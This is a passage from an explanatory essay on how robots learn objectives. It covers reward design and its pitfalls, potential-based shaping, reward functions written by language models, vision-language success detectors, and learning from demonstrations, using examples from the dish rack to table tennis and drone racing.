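Here t is the first step and h is everything after it. The first step can add to the total and scale the value of what comes later, but it cannot change which continuation is better. The owner's wish about the handles breaks this condition, because the right way to turn the second cup depends on how the first was turned.

A reward can depend on earlier events if the state includes a record of them. For example, if the robot's camera can see the first cup in the rack, the state includes the direction of its handle, and the reward can be one point for a second cup whose handle points the same way. A reward machine uses a small finite state machine to record what has happened so far and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express a task of this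 kind that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the robot eventually reaches A", can also express that task, but it cannot express some other tasks that Markov rewards can.

Memory doesn't help with every goal, because some goals break one of the first four conditions. Suppose the owner wants speed but will accept at most one broken cup in a hundred. A careful method takes 20 seconds per cup and breaks none, while a hasty one takes 5 seconds and breaks two in a hundred, so the owner has to choose the careful one. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each cup, and on heads uses a third method that takes 30 seconds and breaks none. If it uses the hasty method on tails, it averages 17.5 seconds per cup and breaks one in a hundred, which the owner allows. If it uses the careful method on tails, it averages 25 seconds, so the owner now prefers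 the hasty one. No reward function can reproduce this reversal, because using the third method half the time halves the difference in expected total reward between the careful and hasty methods but doesn't change which is larger. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about objectives with strict limits, using a more abstract example.

In practice, a designer would replace the limit with a penalty for each broken cup, which is a different goal but may lead to similar behaviour. The designer must then choose the size of the penalty, and Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark about how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

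None of this is a strong argument for demonstrations, because a robot without the memory that the reward needed cannot copy the teacher properly either. Suppose a teacher points both handles left in half of the demonstrations and both right in the other half. A robot that sees only which cup it is holding, and copies how often the teacher turned each cup each way, will match the handles only half the time. A teacher can convey the goal better by comparing whole attempts, since anybody can see at the end whether the handles match, but the robot still needs the memory to act on that judgement.

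### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

The more common problem is probably that a suitable reward exists but the designer writes a different one. Suppose the robot at the dish rack gets 1 point each time it places a cup and loses 0.01 points per second. If it places one cup in 5 seconds, it earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points. It earns more, 10 − 1 = 9 points, if it spends 100 seconds taking the same cup out and putting it back until it has placed it ten times.

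This fault could stay hidden while there are still cups on the counter. Putting a new cup in the rack earns 0.95 points in 5 seconds, whereas taking out a cup already in the rack and putting it back earns 0.90 points in 10 seconds, so the robot earns the most by clearing the counter first. It starts taking cups out only when there are none left to put in. A designer who stopped each test as soon as the counter was clear would never see the fault.

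Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a very similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Suppose it earned one point for each metre of approach. Each lap of a circle 60 metres across would earn 60 points on the way towards the goal and lose none on the way back. With the goal a kilometre away, the bicycle would earn more from 17 laps than from riding straight there.

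Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) made a wider range of mistakes with a simulated robot arm. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone is easy to write correctly, but the arm never learned the whole task from it. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for getting the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least three centimetres off the table, with 1 for the stack.

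These partial rewards failed in three ways during design. In one version, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. In another, it picked up the brick and kept holding it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The designers had measured the brick's height at the wrong point, and a flip was apparently enough to raise that point.

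Popov and colleagues found a combination of rewards that worked, and their best controller stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials. But they found it by watching the arm fail, which is easy in simulation and riskier with a real robot handling breakable objects. They describe the effort as considerable and warn that a small mistake can make learning fail completely.

A reward can also be wrong without producing behavior as odd as the flipped brick. One reward suggested earlier for the dish rack gave one point for each cup placed and subtracted ten for each one broken. If the robot breaks a fraction p of the cups and places the rest, it earns (1 − p) − 10p points per cup on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. A robot that breaks one cup in twelve therefore scores higher than one that leaves them all on the counter. Few owners would agree with that ranking, and the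 designer may not have realized that the chosen point values implied it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars, asking how often a car could crash before driving earned less reward than staying parked. For many of the functions, that crash rate was far higher than the rate for human drivers. The designers of these functions had given crashes a large penalty without working out how it compared with all the small positive rewards.

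Booth, Knox and colleagues later found that experts mostly choose such numbers by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the robot learns something acceptable. In their experiments, a reward tuned this way could work well with one learning algorithm and its settings but badly with another. Experts designing rewards for a small simulated task also tended to score each state and action by how good it looked on its own. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total, so scores that each look sensible can still add up to the wrong behaviour, as they do when the robot replaces one cup ten times.

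### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The dish-rack fault is easy to fix once someone notices it. If the robot loses a point each time it takes a cup out, ten placements and nine removals in 100 seconds earn 10 − 9 − 1 = 0 points, while placing the cup once still earns 0.95.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general rule for partial rewards of this kind. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising the state is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward

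F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. Adding such a reward is called shaping in the literature, and with this formula it never changes which policy is best.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory, discounting each one. The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

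All policies start from the same state s₀. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. Klassen's slides give the proof for single actions. The best total the robot can get after taking action a in state s falls by Φ(s), whichever action it takes, so the best action is still the best. Policies that are good but not optimal also stay good.

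For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, riding away then loses as much reward as riding back gains, so a full lap gains nothing. For the cups, the designer could give a potential of 0.5 to states in which the gripper holds a cup. Picking a cup up then adds 0.5 and putting it down subtracts 0.5, whether it goes into the rack or back on the counter. This rewards the arm early for grasping, but the arm gains nothing by grasping repeatedly. Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, extends this to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

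The guarantee covers only the added reward. If the original reward makes replacing the same cup ten times the best policy, that will still be the best policy after shaping. The designer also has to find a useful potential. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy if Φ(s) is the highest total reward the robot can achieve from s, but a designer who knew this for every state would already have more or less solved the task. An estimate can be enough in simple cases. For a robot crossing a grid in which each move succeeds four times out of five, Ng and colleagues based their estimate on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

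For more complicated robots, the benefit may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid learned only slightly faster with this kind of shaping than with ordinary partial rewards. However, the results depended less on how heavily the designers weighted each term, which should save some trial and error.

### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write short programs, such as reward functions, by trial and error. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues presented Eureka, a system that did this with GPT-4. Eureka gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions. Eureka then trained a policy with each one, sent GPT-4 a summary of how training had gone, and had it write improved versions of the best reward function. Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83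 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

Eureka needed a measure of success for each task to determine which reward was best, and people had already written those measures. It therefore automated the tuning that Popov and colleagues did by hand, but people still chose the objective. This saves work when success is easy to define but hard to reach, as with the Lego bricks. It doesn't help an owner who can't say what a well-loaded rack looks like.

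Today's language models are far better than GPT-4 at programming and at predicting what people usually want. A model asked to write a reward for the dish rack might well include the removal penalty unprompted. But it would have to guess how this family feels about chipped mugs, just as a human designer would. Technical problems also remain, as the fallen humanoid in Berman and colleagues' tests showed.

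### Objectives that the robot cannot measure

Eureka's rewards ran in a simulator, where a program can look up the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate them from camera images. Popov and colleagues note that even locating two Lego bricks would take extra equipment on a real arm. Measuring whether a shirt is neatly folded is harder still. A designer may therefore know exactly what to reward and still be unable to write the reward function, because it needs an input that no sensor provides.

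One option is to train a small network to distinguish pictures of a finished task from pictures of an unfinished one, and reward the robot when the network classifies the task as finished. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites HIL-SERL, a well-known real-robot system, as an example. The designer no longer needs a formula, but somebody has to provide examples of success and failure for every new task.

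A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, might not need those examples. Liu and colleagues tested one on a simulated task in which a robot arm closes a tap. Given only the current picture, the model judged success correctly in 42 per cent of cases. When it was also given pictures of the starting scene and the finished task, it was right every time. The arm's position also mattered. The model made no mistakes when the arm was roughly where it would be in an expert's video, but recognised only 20 per cent of the successes when the arm was elsewhere.

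Their system is designed around these weaknesses. They adapt a video generator to the task with a few expert videos, and it generates a video of the task succeeding from the robot's actual starting scene. During each attempt, a small network compares the camera's images with the end of that video. If none is close, the system counts the attempt as a failure without querying the large model. Otherwise, it picks the closest image and asks the model once whether the task is complete. Because successes are rare at first, the robot also gets a smaller reward for following the video. The system beat five other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks and all three real ones. The extra reward makes it hard to say how much of that advantage comes from the success detector.

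The rival models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly estimate progress instead. A progress model takes a video of the robot as input and outputs a number for how much of the task is done, so the robot can receive some reward for half a fold. Several research groups released general-purpose progress models in late 2025 and 2026, including Robometer, which was trained partly on comparisons between robot videos.

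These models tend to classify failures as successes. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on videos of 30 successful and 30 failed episodes of real robots doing precise work. Robometer correctly classified all 30 successes but only 6 of the failures. The other three correctly classified 1, 8 and 14 of the failures.

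This kind of error is especially harmful in reinforcement learning because a robot fails most of the time early in training. If it succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge that accepts every success and 80 per cent of failures, as Robometer did in that test, would reward 10 successes and 72 failures. The robot would then learn whatever the failures had in common. A judge that misses successes, as Liu and colleagues' model did when the arm was in an unfamiliar place, wastes practice but is less likely to teach the robot something wrong.

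Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, try to make a progress model withhold its reward when it is unsure. RARM needs one video of the task going well. It works as follows:

1. Before it sees any robot task, a network learns from ordinary videos to recognise whether two clips of five frames come from the same stretch of a video. Clips played backwards count as mismatches, so the network also learns the direction in which things change.
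2. The system cuts the video of the successful run into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to when it occurs.
3. While the robot practises, the network compares its latest clip with all the clips from the successful run and finds the best match.
4. If the match is good enough, and lies further along than anything the robot has reached before, the robot gets one point. Otherwise it gets nothing.

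The robot is rewarded only once for each level of progress, so it could not earn points by putting the same cup back again. Yang and colleagues also compared a successful attempt at folding cloth with a failed one. With the threshold in its last step, RARM gave the failed attempt 0.50 times as much reward as the successful one, compared with 0.88 for Robometer and 0.97 for the model with the highest ratio. Without the threshold, RARM gave the failure 1.89 times as much as the success. This was a single pair of attempts, and a failed fold should earn something if its first half was good, but the result shows that removing the threshold can make the reward favor failure.

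They then used the rewards to improve a vision-language-action model on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials, before practice and after 90 practice episodes with each reward.

| Task | Before practice | Reward for success only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
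| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

When the robot had to pass an object from one arm to the other, Robometer's detailed reward worked much worse than a simple success-or-failure signal. It worked slightly better than that signal for folding clothes, where the robot rarely completed a fold by chance and so learned little from a reward for success alone. Yang's and Li's groups were both promoting their own methods, so they had no reason to show Robometer at its best, but they found the same fault using different robots and tasks.

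RARM has limitations too. Yang and colleagues expect trouble with details that a camera doesn't show well, such as whether a grip is firm, with big changes of viewpoint, and with repetitive tasks, in which similar pictures occur at different stages. Loading a dish rack is one such task, since the arm makes nearly the same movement for the third cup as for the ninth.

### What people still supply

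With RARM, the robot uses its one demonstration to measure its progress through the task instead of copying the teacher's actions, so it can learn things that the teacher never did. In simulated tests, Yang and colleagues pushed the arm 10 centimetres off course in the middle of the task, though the demonstration contained no pushes or recoveries. Robots trained with RARM still succeeded 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent when undisturbed. After a push of 20 centimetres, the rate was 48.2 per cent.

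Popov and colleagues had found another way to reduce how much a teacher must provide. They started each of the simulated arm's attempts at a random point along the path of a trained controller that could already stack the bricks. The arm then learned the whole task from a single reward for a finished stack, without the partial rewards that had caused so much trouble. They suggest that a human demonstrator could take the controller's place.

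In both cases, a person's example replaces a formula that is hard to write, and the robot still learns by trial and error. Teaching and rewards work well together, which weakens the case for teaching as an alternative to rewards. It also weakens the claim that reward-based learning needs no human input. Among the methods discussed here that worked on real robots, Liu and colleagues' needs a few expert videos for each task, while RARM needs one video and a robot policy that has already learned from demonstrations.

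An example of success doesn't show which parts of it matter. If the owner's rack has a gap on the left in the video, the robot can't determine from the video whether the gap is for the big pan or the cups had run out. Inferring this from demonstrations is a separate problem. A vision-language model has one advantage here, because the question it is given is in ordinary language and the owner could add "with room for the big pan", much as the owner of the red-handled knife could tell a coding agent about rust.

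Someone also has to check the success labels. In Li and colleagues' test, Robometer labeled 54 of the 60 episodes as successes, but 24 of those were failures. A designer who relied on it would have to review those 54 videos and discard nearly half, which takes less skill than demonstrating the task but may well take more time.

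## Optimal behaviour that only a human can show

Some advocates of teaching go further than Ravichandar and colleagues and claim that a robot can reach certain optimal behaviour only if a human demonstrates it. This can mean that the standard is how people behave. Nobody can tell whether a robot walks naturally without knowing how people walk, and the right way to fold a family's towels is the way the family folds them. It can also mean that the standard is easy to write down, but a robot searching by trial and error won't find behaviour that meets it.

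These claims need different evidence. If people decide what counts as optimal, the robot needs some information from them, though perhaps not a demonstration. If the problem is that the search takes too long, a human example is one of several ways to shorten it.

### Human conduct as the standard

More than one gait can satisfy a reward for moving forwards. When Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, trained a simulated humanoid with such a reward, it learned a very odd sideways skip. They then kept the reward but started each attempt in a pose from recordings of people, and the gait became much more natural, though still awkward. The starting poses evidently influenced which gait the humanoid learned.

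To get a walk that looked human, they replaced the reward formula with a classifier, a network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from a person's. Training repeats three steps:

1. The humanoid moves under its current policy. For each moment, the classifier outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the moment comes from a human recording.
2. The policy gets a reward of −log(1 − D) and changes so as to earn more. A moment with D = 0.1 earns 0.11, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.
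3. The classifier trains on the new movements and learns to detect whatever differences remain.

Less than 30 seconds of human walking was enough, even though the recordings contained no motor commands, came from people with different bodies, and sometimes showed feet floating above the floor or sinking into it. At first, the classifier compared every joint angle, and the method failed, with the arms jerking about. It worked much better when the classifier received only how the body moved and turned, and where the hands, feet and head were relative to the pelvis. For some unusual styles, such as a drunken walk, a single clip of about ten seconds was enough.

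This is good evidence that a human example can replace a formula nobody knows how to write, but weaker evidence for a human teacher, because the recordings came from a public archive and the people in them weren't teaching a robot. Merel and colleagues had no objective measure of how human the result looked, so they judged it by eye.

If people judge the result anyway, perhaps their judgement could replace the demonstration. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person choose the better of two short clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. The robot didn't need a demonstration, which no person could have given with its body.

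In theory, a few comparisons can rule out most candidate rewards. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as speed or the height of the head. They show that each randomly chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining weightings, so seven comparisons rule out more than 99 per cent. But with 100 features, narrowing the range of each weight by just 4.5 per cent also rules out 99 per cent of the weightings, and the robot would still know very little about any single weight. Brown and colleagues add that nobody can pick truly random comparisons in practice.

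Relying on a judge also works poorly early in training, because a humanoid that starts with random movements falls over in every attempt. Choosing the more natural of two falls teaches it little about walking. The recordings gave Merel's robot examples of good walking from the start.

For a robot that has to pass people politely in a corridor, the judgement of the people it passes may be better evidence than a recording of pedestrians. The recording shows how much room people give each other, but they may want more room from a heavy machine on wheels. A robot that copied the pedestrians perfectly could still make everyone uneasy. However, people can object only after the robot has passed them, so it would be sensible to start with the pedestrians' distances and widen them.

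"In thirds, with the label inside" completely describes many families' rule for folding towels. Few people could describe a natural gait as completely, so a demonstration is much more useful for teaching a robot to walk naturally.

### Twenty steps and one reward

Suppose a robot has to take 20 steps, choosing one of 10 actions at each, and gets a point at the end only if all 20 choices were right. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a simulator that tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. A teacher who already knows the right sequence can demonstrate it in 20 steps.

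Even here, the robot could eventually find the right sequence without a teacher by searching through all of them. Saying that only a human can show the answer means that this search would be impractical, and whether it is depends on the details of the task.

One of these is the number of acceptable answers. Suppose three of the ten actions are acceptable at every step. A random sequence then succeeds with probability 0.3²⁰, and the simulator takes about eight hours on average to find one that works. If five are acceptable, it takes about a second. Robot tasks often have more acceptable answers than the puzzle, since there are many ways to put a cup in a rack, but a real arm cannot make a million attempts a second.

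Partial rewards shorten the search further. A robot that gets a signal after every correct step can find the whole answer in at most 200 attempts, ten for each step. A designer who knows what progress looks like can therefore do much of the teacher's work, but may reward the wrong thing. The examples can also come from a machine, as when Jia and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-6 Astra's successful runs.

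The robot can benefit even if it copies the teacher poorly. If it reproduces each choice correctly 70 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right about once in 1,250 attempts. That rate is far too low for imitation alone, but it gives reinforcement learning successes to learn from, which random search would almost never find.

### How much an expert can save

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* how large the saving can be for a similar problem. Their robot moves through a tree, going left or right at every fork, and incurs a cost only at the end of a branch. The costs are random, and their average may differ from branch to branch. They measure learning by regret, the total extra cost the learner incurs over N attempts compared with always taking the best route.

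If the tree has S states, the regret of any reinforcement learning method after N attempts grows at least in proportion to √(SN). A learner with the right kind of expert can keep its regret proportional to ln S, however many attempts it makes. Sun and colleagues call this an exponential saving. In a tree 20 forks deep, S is about 2.1 million, so √S is about 1,450 and ln S is 14.6. Making the tree ten forks deeper multiplies √S by 32 but raises ln S only to 21.5.

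At the first fork, the learner asks the expert for the lowest total loss it could achieve after going each way. If the loss is lower on the left, the learner can ignore the right half of the tree. Each answer halves the remaining tree, so 20 answers are enough.

But Sun and colleagues assume that this expert behaves optimally and can state the future cost of any action in any state the learner reaches. Most human teachers fall far short of that. A person steering a robot arm shows which action they chose, but rarely knows how much worse the alternatives would have been. When the expert's estimates are noisy but right on average, the regret on the tree still grows only slowly with S, though it also grows with √N.

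The tree is also an extreme case, since every branch has to be explored separately. For general environments with a finite number of states and actions, Sun and colleagues find a gap of about √(HAS), where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of states. With 20 steps, 10 actions and 1,000 states, the gap is a factor of about 450. This is the ratio between the guarantees for their method and for a good reinforcement learning method. Either method may do better than its guarantee, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

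The theorem doesn't require the expert to be human. In their robot simulations, Sun and colleagues used programs trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. The results support learning from an expert when there is one, but they also show that reward alone was enough to produce the experts for those tasks.

### Ball-in-a-cup and a simulated hand

In a well-known early experiment, described in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters taught a real robot arm to play the children's game ball-in-a-cup. The arm had seven joints and a cup fixed to its end, with a small wooden ball hanging from the cup on a 40-centimetre string. It had to swing the ball up and catch it. A person guided the arm through the movement, which took about three seconds, and the robot stored it as 31 numbers per joint. The robot reproduced the movement quite accurately, but the ball missed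 the cup by several centimetres. After about 75 rounds of practice, the robot caught the ball regularly.

The reward explains why such a poor copy was so useful. As the ball fell past the rim, the robot received

exp(−100 d²)

where d is the horizontal distance between ball and cup. If d is in metres, a miss of 5 centimetres earned 0.78, a miss of 30 centimetres earned 0.0001, and a ball that never rose above the rim earned nothing. The robot varied its movement at random and then shifted towards the variations that had earned more. Suppose it changed one of its numbers by +2 and earned 0.9, then changed it by −2 and earned 0.3. In simplified form, the new change is the average weighted by reward:

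(2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = +1

If both attempts had earned zero reward, the formula would have given 0/0, and the robot could not have calculated which way to adjust. The demonstration put the arm close enough for its mistakes to earn different rewards.

Kober and Peters judged that the robot could not start from an arbitrary movement because there were too many possibilities. They were probably right for a real arm at the time, but they didn't test it. Their experiment shows that a demonstration followed by practice works, but not whether the demonstration was necessary.

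Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) made the comparison in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, using a simulated hand with 24 joints. The hand had to move a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen to a given angle. For each task they collected 25 demonstrations, mostly from people wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset. The hand first learned to copy these. It then practised with a reward only for success, while a second term in the training pulled it towards the demonstrations. This term shrank by 5 per cent every round, so 8 per cent of it was left after 50 rounds.

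The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time the hand needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations, reward for success only | No demonstrations, partial rewards | No demonstrations, reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | Never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

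The last column supports the claim about search, because in three of the four tasks the hand never succeeded by chance, so it learned nothing. The middle column shows an exception to the claim, since the hand could learn without demonstrations if designers put enough work into the reward. But this took longer, and the hand learned strange grips and performed worse when the object's size or weight changed.

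Rajeswaran and colleagues report that demonstrations made learning almost 30 times faster on the ball-moving task, but the training hours they list work out to a factor of 17. The factor of 29 is for the pen task, which people couldn't demonstrate well in virtual reality because they couldn't feel the pen. A program that had already learned the task from partial rewards supplied the examples instead, and the 3.3 hours listed for the pen task don't include that program's training.

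Imitation alone wasn't enough either. The hand that had only copied the demonstrations could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. As in the puzzle, imitation was still a good starting point for practice, even though it mostly failed on its own.

Researchers have since found other ways to shrink the search. *PCHands* (2025) describes a robot hand's posture with a few typical combinations of joint movements instead of one number per joint. A 16-joint hand with five possible positions per joint would have about 153 billion postures, while two combinations with five settings each give 25. In simulated tests on several hands, this sped up learning in most cases, whether there were 50 human demonstrations per task or none. With demonstrations, one or two combinations mostly worked better than four.

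### Can a robot outperform its teacher?

Like Ravichandar's group, Rajeswaran and colleagues say that pure imitation limits a robot to its teacher's level. They reason that a robot that only copies has no measure of how well the task is going.

Even a robot that only imitates its teacher can do slightly better than the teacher, by leaving out random mistakes. Suppose a teacher turns each cup the right way nine times in ten. The teacher gets ten cups in a row right only 35 per cent of the time, but a robot that always makes the teacher's most common choice gets them right every time. The robot would still copy a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

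A robot can avoid more mistakes if somebody marks them in the demonstrations it learns from. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) marked the moments when the person demonstrating began to correct an error. A network learned from these marks to score how well the task was going, and the robot gave less weight to movements that made things worse. Average success across four tasks on a real arm, including folding a towel and opening a drawer, rose from 41 per cent with ordinary copying to 80 per cent. The robot's good movements still all came from people, so the method brings it closer to its teachers' best performance, but the results don't show that it can surpass them.

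Brown and colleagues went further, with a method that learns what the teacher was aiming for and then pursues it by trial and error. Normally a person would have to rank several demonstrations from worst to best, but their system, D-REX, creates the ranking itself:

1. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. It makes deliberately worse versions of the policy by replacing some of the actions with random ones. One version might act at random a quarter of the time, another half the time.
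3. It ranks the resulting attempts by how random they were, on the assumption that more randomness means worse performance.
4. It trains a network to give each state a reward, so that attempts higher in the ranking get a larger total.
5. It uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible, which may be more than any of the demonstrations earned.

At the dish rack, random actions would leave fewer cups in the slots, so the network would learn to reward cups in slots. The robot could then try to fill the rack faster than its teacher did. However, random actions also disrupt bad habits. If the teacher always tapped each cup on the counter first, the taps would become rarer as the randomness increased, and the network might learn to reward tapping too.

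Brown and colleagues prove that the robot will outperform its teacher if

J* − J_teacher > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here J* is the best possible total reward, J_teacher is the average total of the demonstrations, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the robot's behaviour still differs from the best behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and an error of up to 0.01 per state, the last term is 2. If the reward in each state lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. When ε_Φ is negligible, the robot will surpass a teacher who falls more than 2 points short of the best total. With an error of 0.1, the teacher has to fall more than 20 points short. The robot can therefore most easily surpass a mediocre teacher whose aim is clear. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a robot that doesn't meet it may still surpass its teacher.

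In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. A simulated two-legged runner scored 973, compared with 188 for its only demonstration. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 although the demonstrations averaged 3.7. In Q\*bert, D-REX scored more than 26 times as much as the best demonstration by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

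These results probably overstate how well the method works. The teachers were programs that Brown and colleagues had stopped training early, which left plenty of room for improvement. Each result is also the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, which a robot's owner wouldn't have. Still, the results show that a robot can outperform its teacher when it learns the aim and then practises, and they suggest that even a clumsy teacher can convey that aim.

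### Go, table tennis and drone racing

Go is the clearest case of machines first relying on human examples and then doing without them. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves from millions of positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules and the result of each game. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

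Go has far more possible games than the 20-step puzzle has sequences, yet a program can learn it by playing against itself, so a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a human example necessary. Even when two programs play at random, one of them wins, so the learner gets some information from every game. As it improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games close. A computer can also simulate Go perfectly. A robot at the dish rack has neither advantage, because a thousand random attempts may all fail in the same way and a simulated wet plate only roughly resembles a real one.

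Table tennis is much closer to ordinary robotics. Sony AI's robot Ace has an arm with eight joints and a network of cameras. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, who has been fifth. Hirano thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Some of the matches were internal tests without outside umpires, but those against Kihara and Hirano had licensed umpires.

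Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* describes how Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation, over millions of virtual rallies that included games against itself. A separate search found its serves. Nobody had to demonstrate the strokes, but human players supplied shots for Ace to learn to return. Sony AI trained it on incoming shots from its matches, including those against professionals, and used data from play to improve the simulated physics. As the shots got faster, the engineers also added a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive.

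Drone racing is a similar case. At a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, an autonomous drone flying at nearly 100 kilometres per hour beat three former world champions (Adrien, 2026, *À 100 km/h, un drone FPV autonome bat des champions humains*; DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). The winning team, from Delft University of Technology, had trained its flight controller by reinforcement learning. In a race, the clock gives an objective score, and engineers can reward progress from gate to gate. They can also simulate a drone in the air far more accurately than a robot hand in a pile of laundry.

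Neither result refutes the claim that human conduct can be the standard, because both were judged by score. The two standards gave different results in August 2026, when humanoid robots played table tennis at a tournament in Beijing. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the University of Hong Kong's team aimed from the start to make its robot play more like a human. The team recorded more than 100 hours of coaches and professional players, according to *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 新京报. The team's leader said that its robot's returns were more varied and human-like, while some other teams' robots hardly moved their legs. The Hong Kong team lost the final 2–0 to a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

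One final is weak evidence about which training method works better, especially because several teams combined methods. Tsinghua University's robot learned from rewards in games against itself and from recordings of students in motion-capture suits, according to 北京日报's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026). It won its group but missed the semi-finals. A team that only wants to win can use human recordings as a shortcut and drop them if practice alone works better. The Hong Kong team couldn't have dropped its recordings as easily, because a robot that won every match without moving its feet would still not have met the team's goal.

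## Who should teach the robot

The Hong Kong team chose coaches and professional players to teach its table tennis robot. The choice of teacher is less obvious for a robot that loads a family's dish rack, because someone who can steer the arm well may not know how the family likes the rack loaded.

### Four abilities of a teacher

Researchers often call the teacher an "expert", a word that covers four different abilities:

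1. doing the task oneself
2. doing it through the robot
3. judging whether an attempt was good
4. saying how to improve it

People can often do a task without being able to teach it to a robot reliably. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to do three jobs with one hand and then teach a robot arm to do them. One job was to wrap a cable around a fixture, which is easy enough for a person. But when the robot replayed their demonstrations, it succeeded only 49 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on how they had controlled it.

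Some people can steer a robot through a task they can't do themselves. At a café in Tokyo, people with severe paralysis who couldn't carry a cup serve customers by steering robots. Another person taught a simulated robot to do backflips just by judging its attempts. But someone who judges well may still not know what to change. An owner who hears the plates clatter knows that something went wrong, but may not know whether the arm came down too fast or let go too early.

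Someone who is good at a task doesn't always know how a robot should do it. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ball-in-a-cup with a heavy ball and a weak robot arm. The robot has to swing the ball several times before throwing it high enough, and even a good player may not know how many swings the robot needs.

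The right teacher depends on whether the robot will learn from demonstrations, evaluations or corrections. Steering the robot through a demonstration takes skill at controlling the robot. Evaluating an attempt takes only judgement, and correcting it takes some idea of what to change.

### Ways to record a demonstration

The recording method determines how much skill with the robot a teacher needs.

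| Method | What it demands of the teacher | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the arm by hand | Some strength, and safe access to an arm that gives way when pushed | Exact positions of the arm, but not how hard the person pushed |
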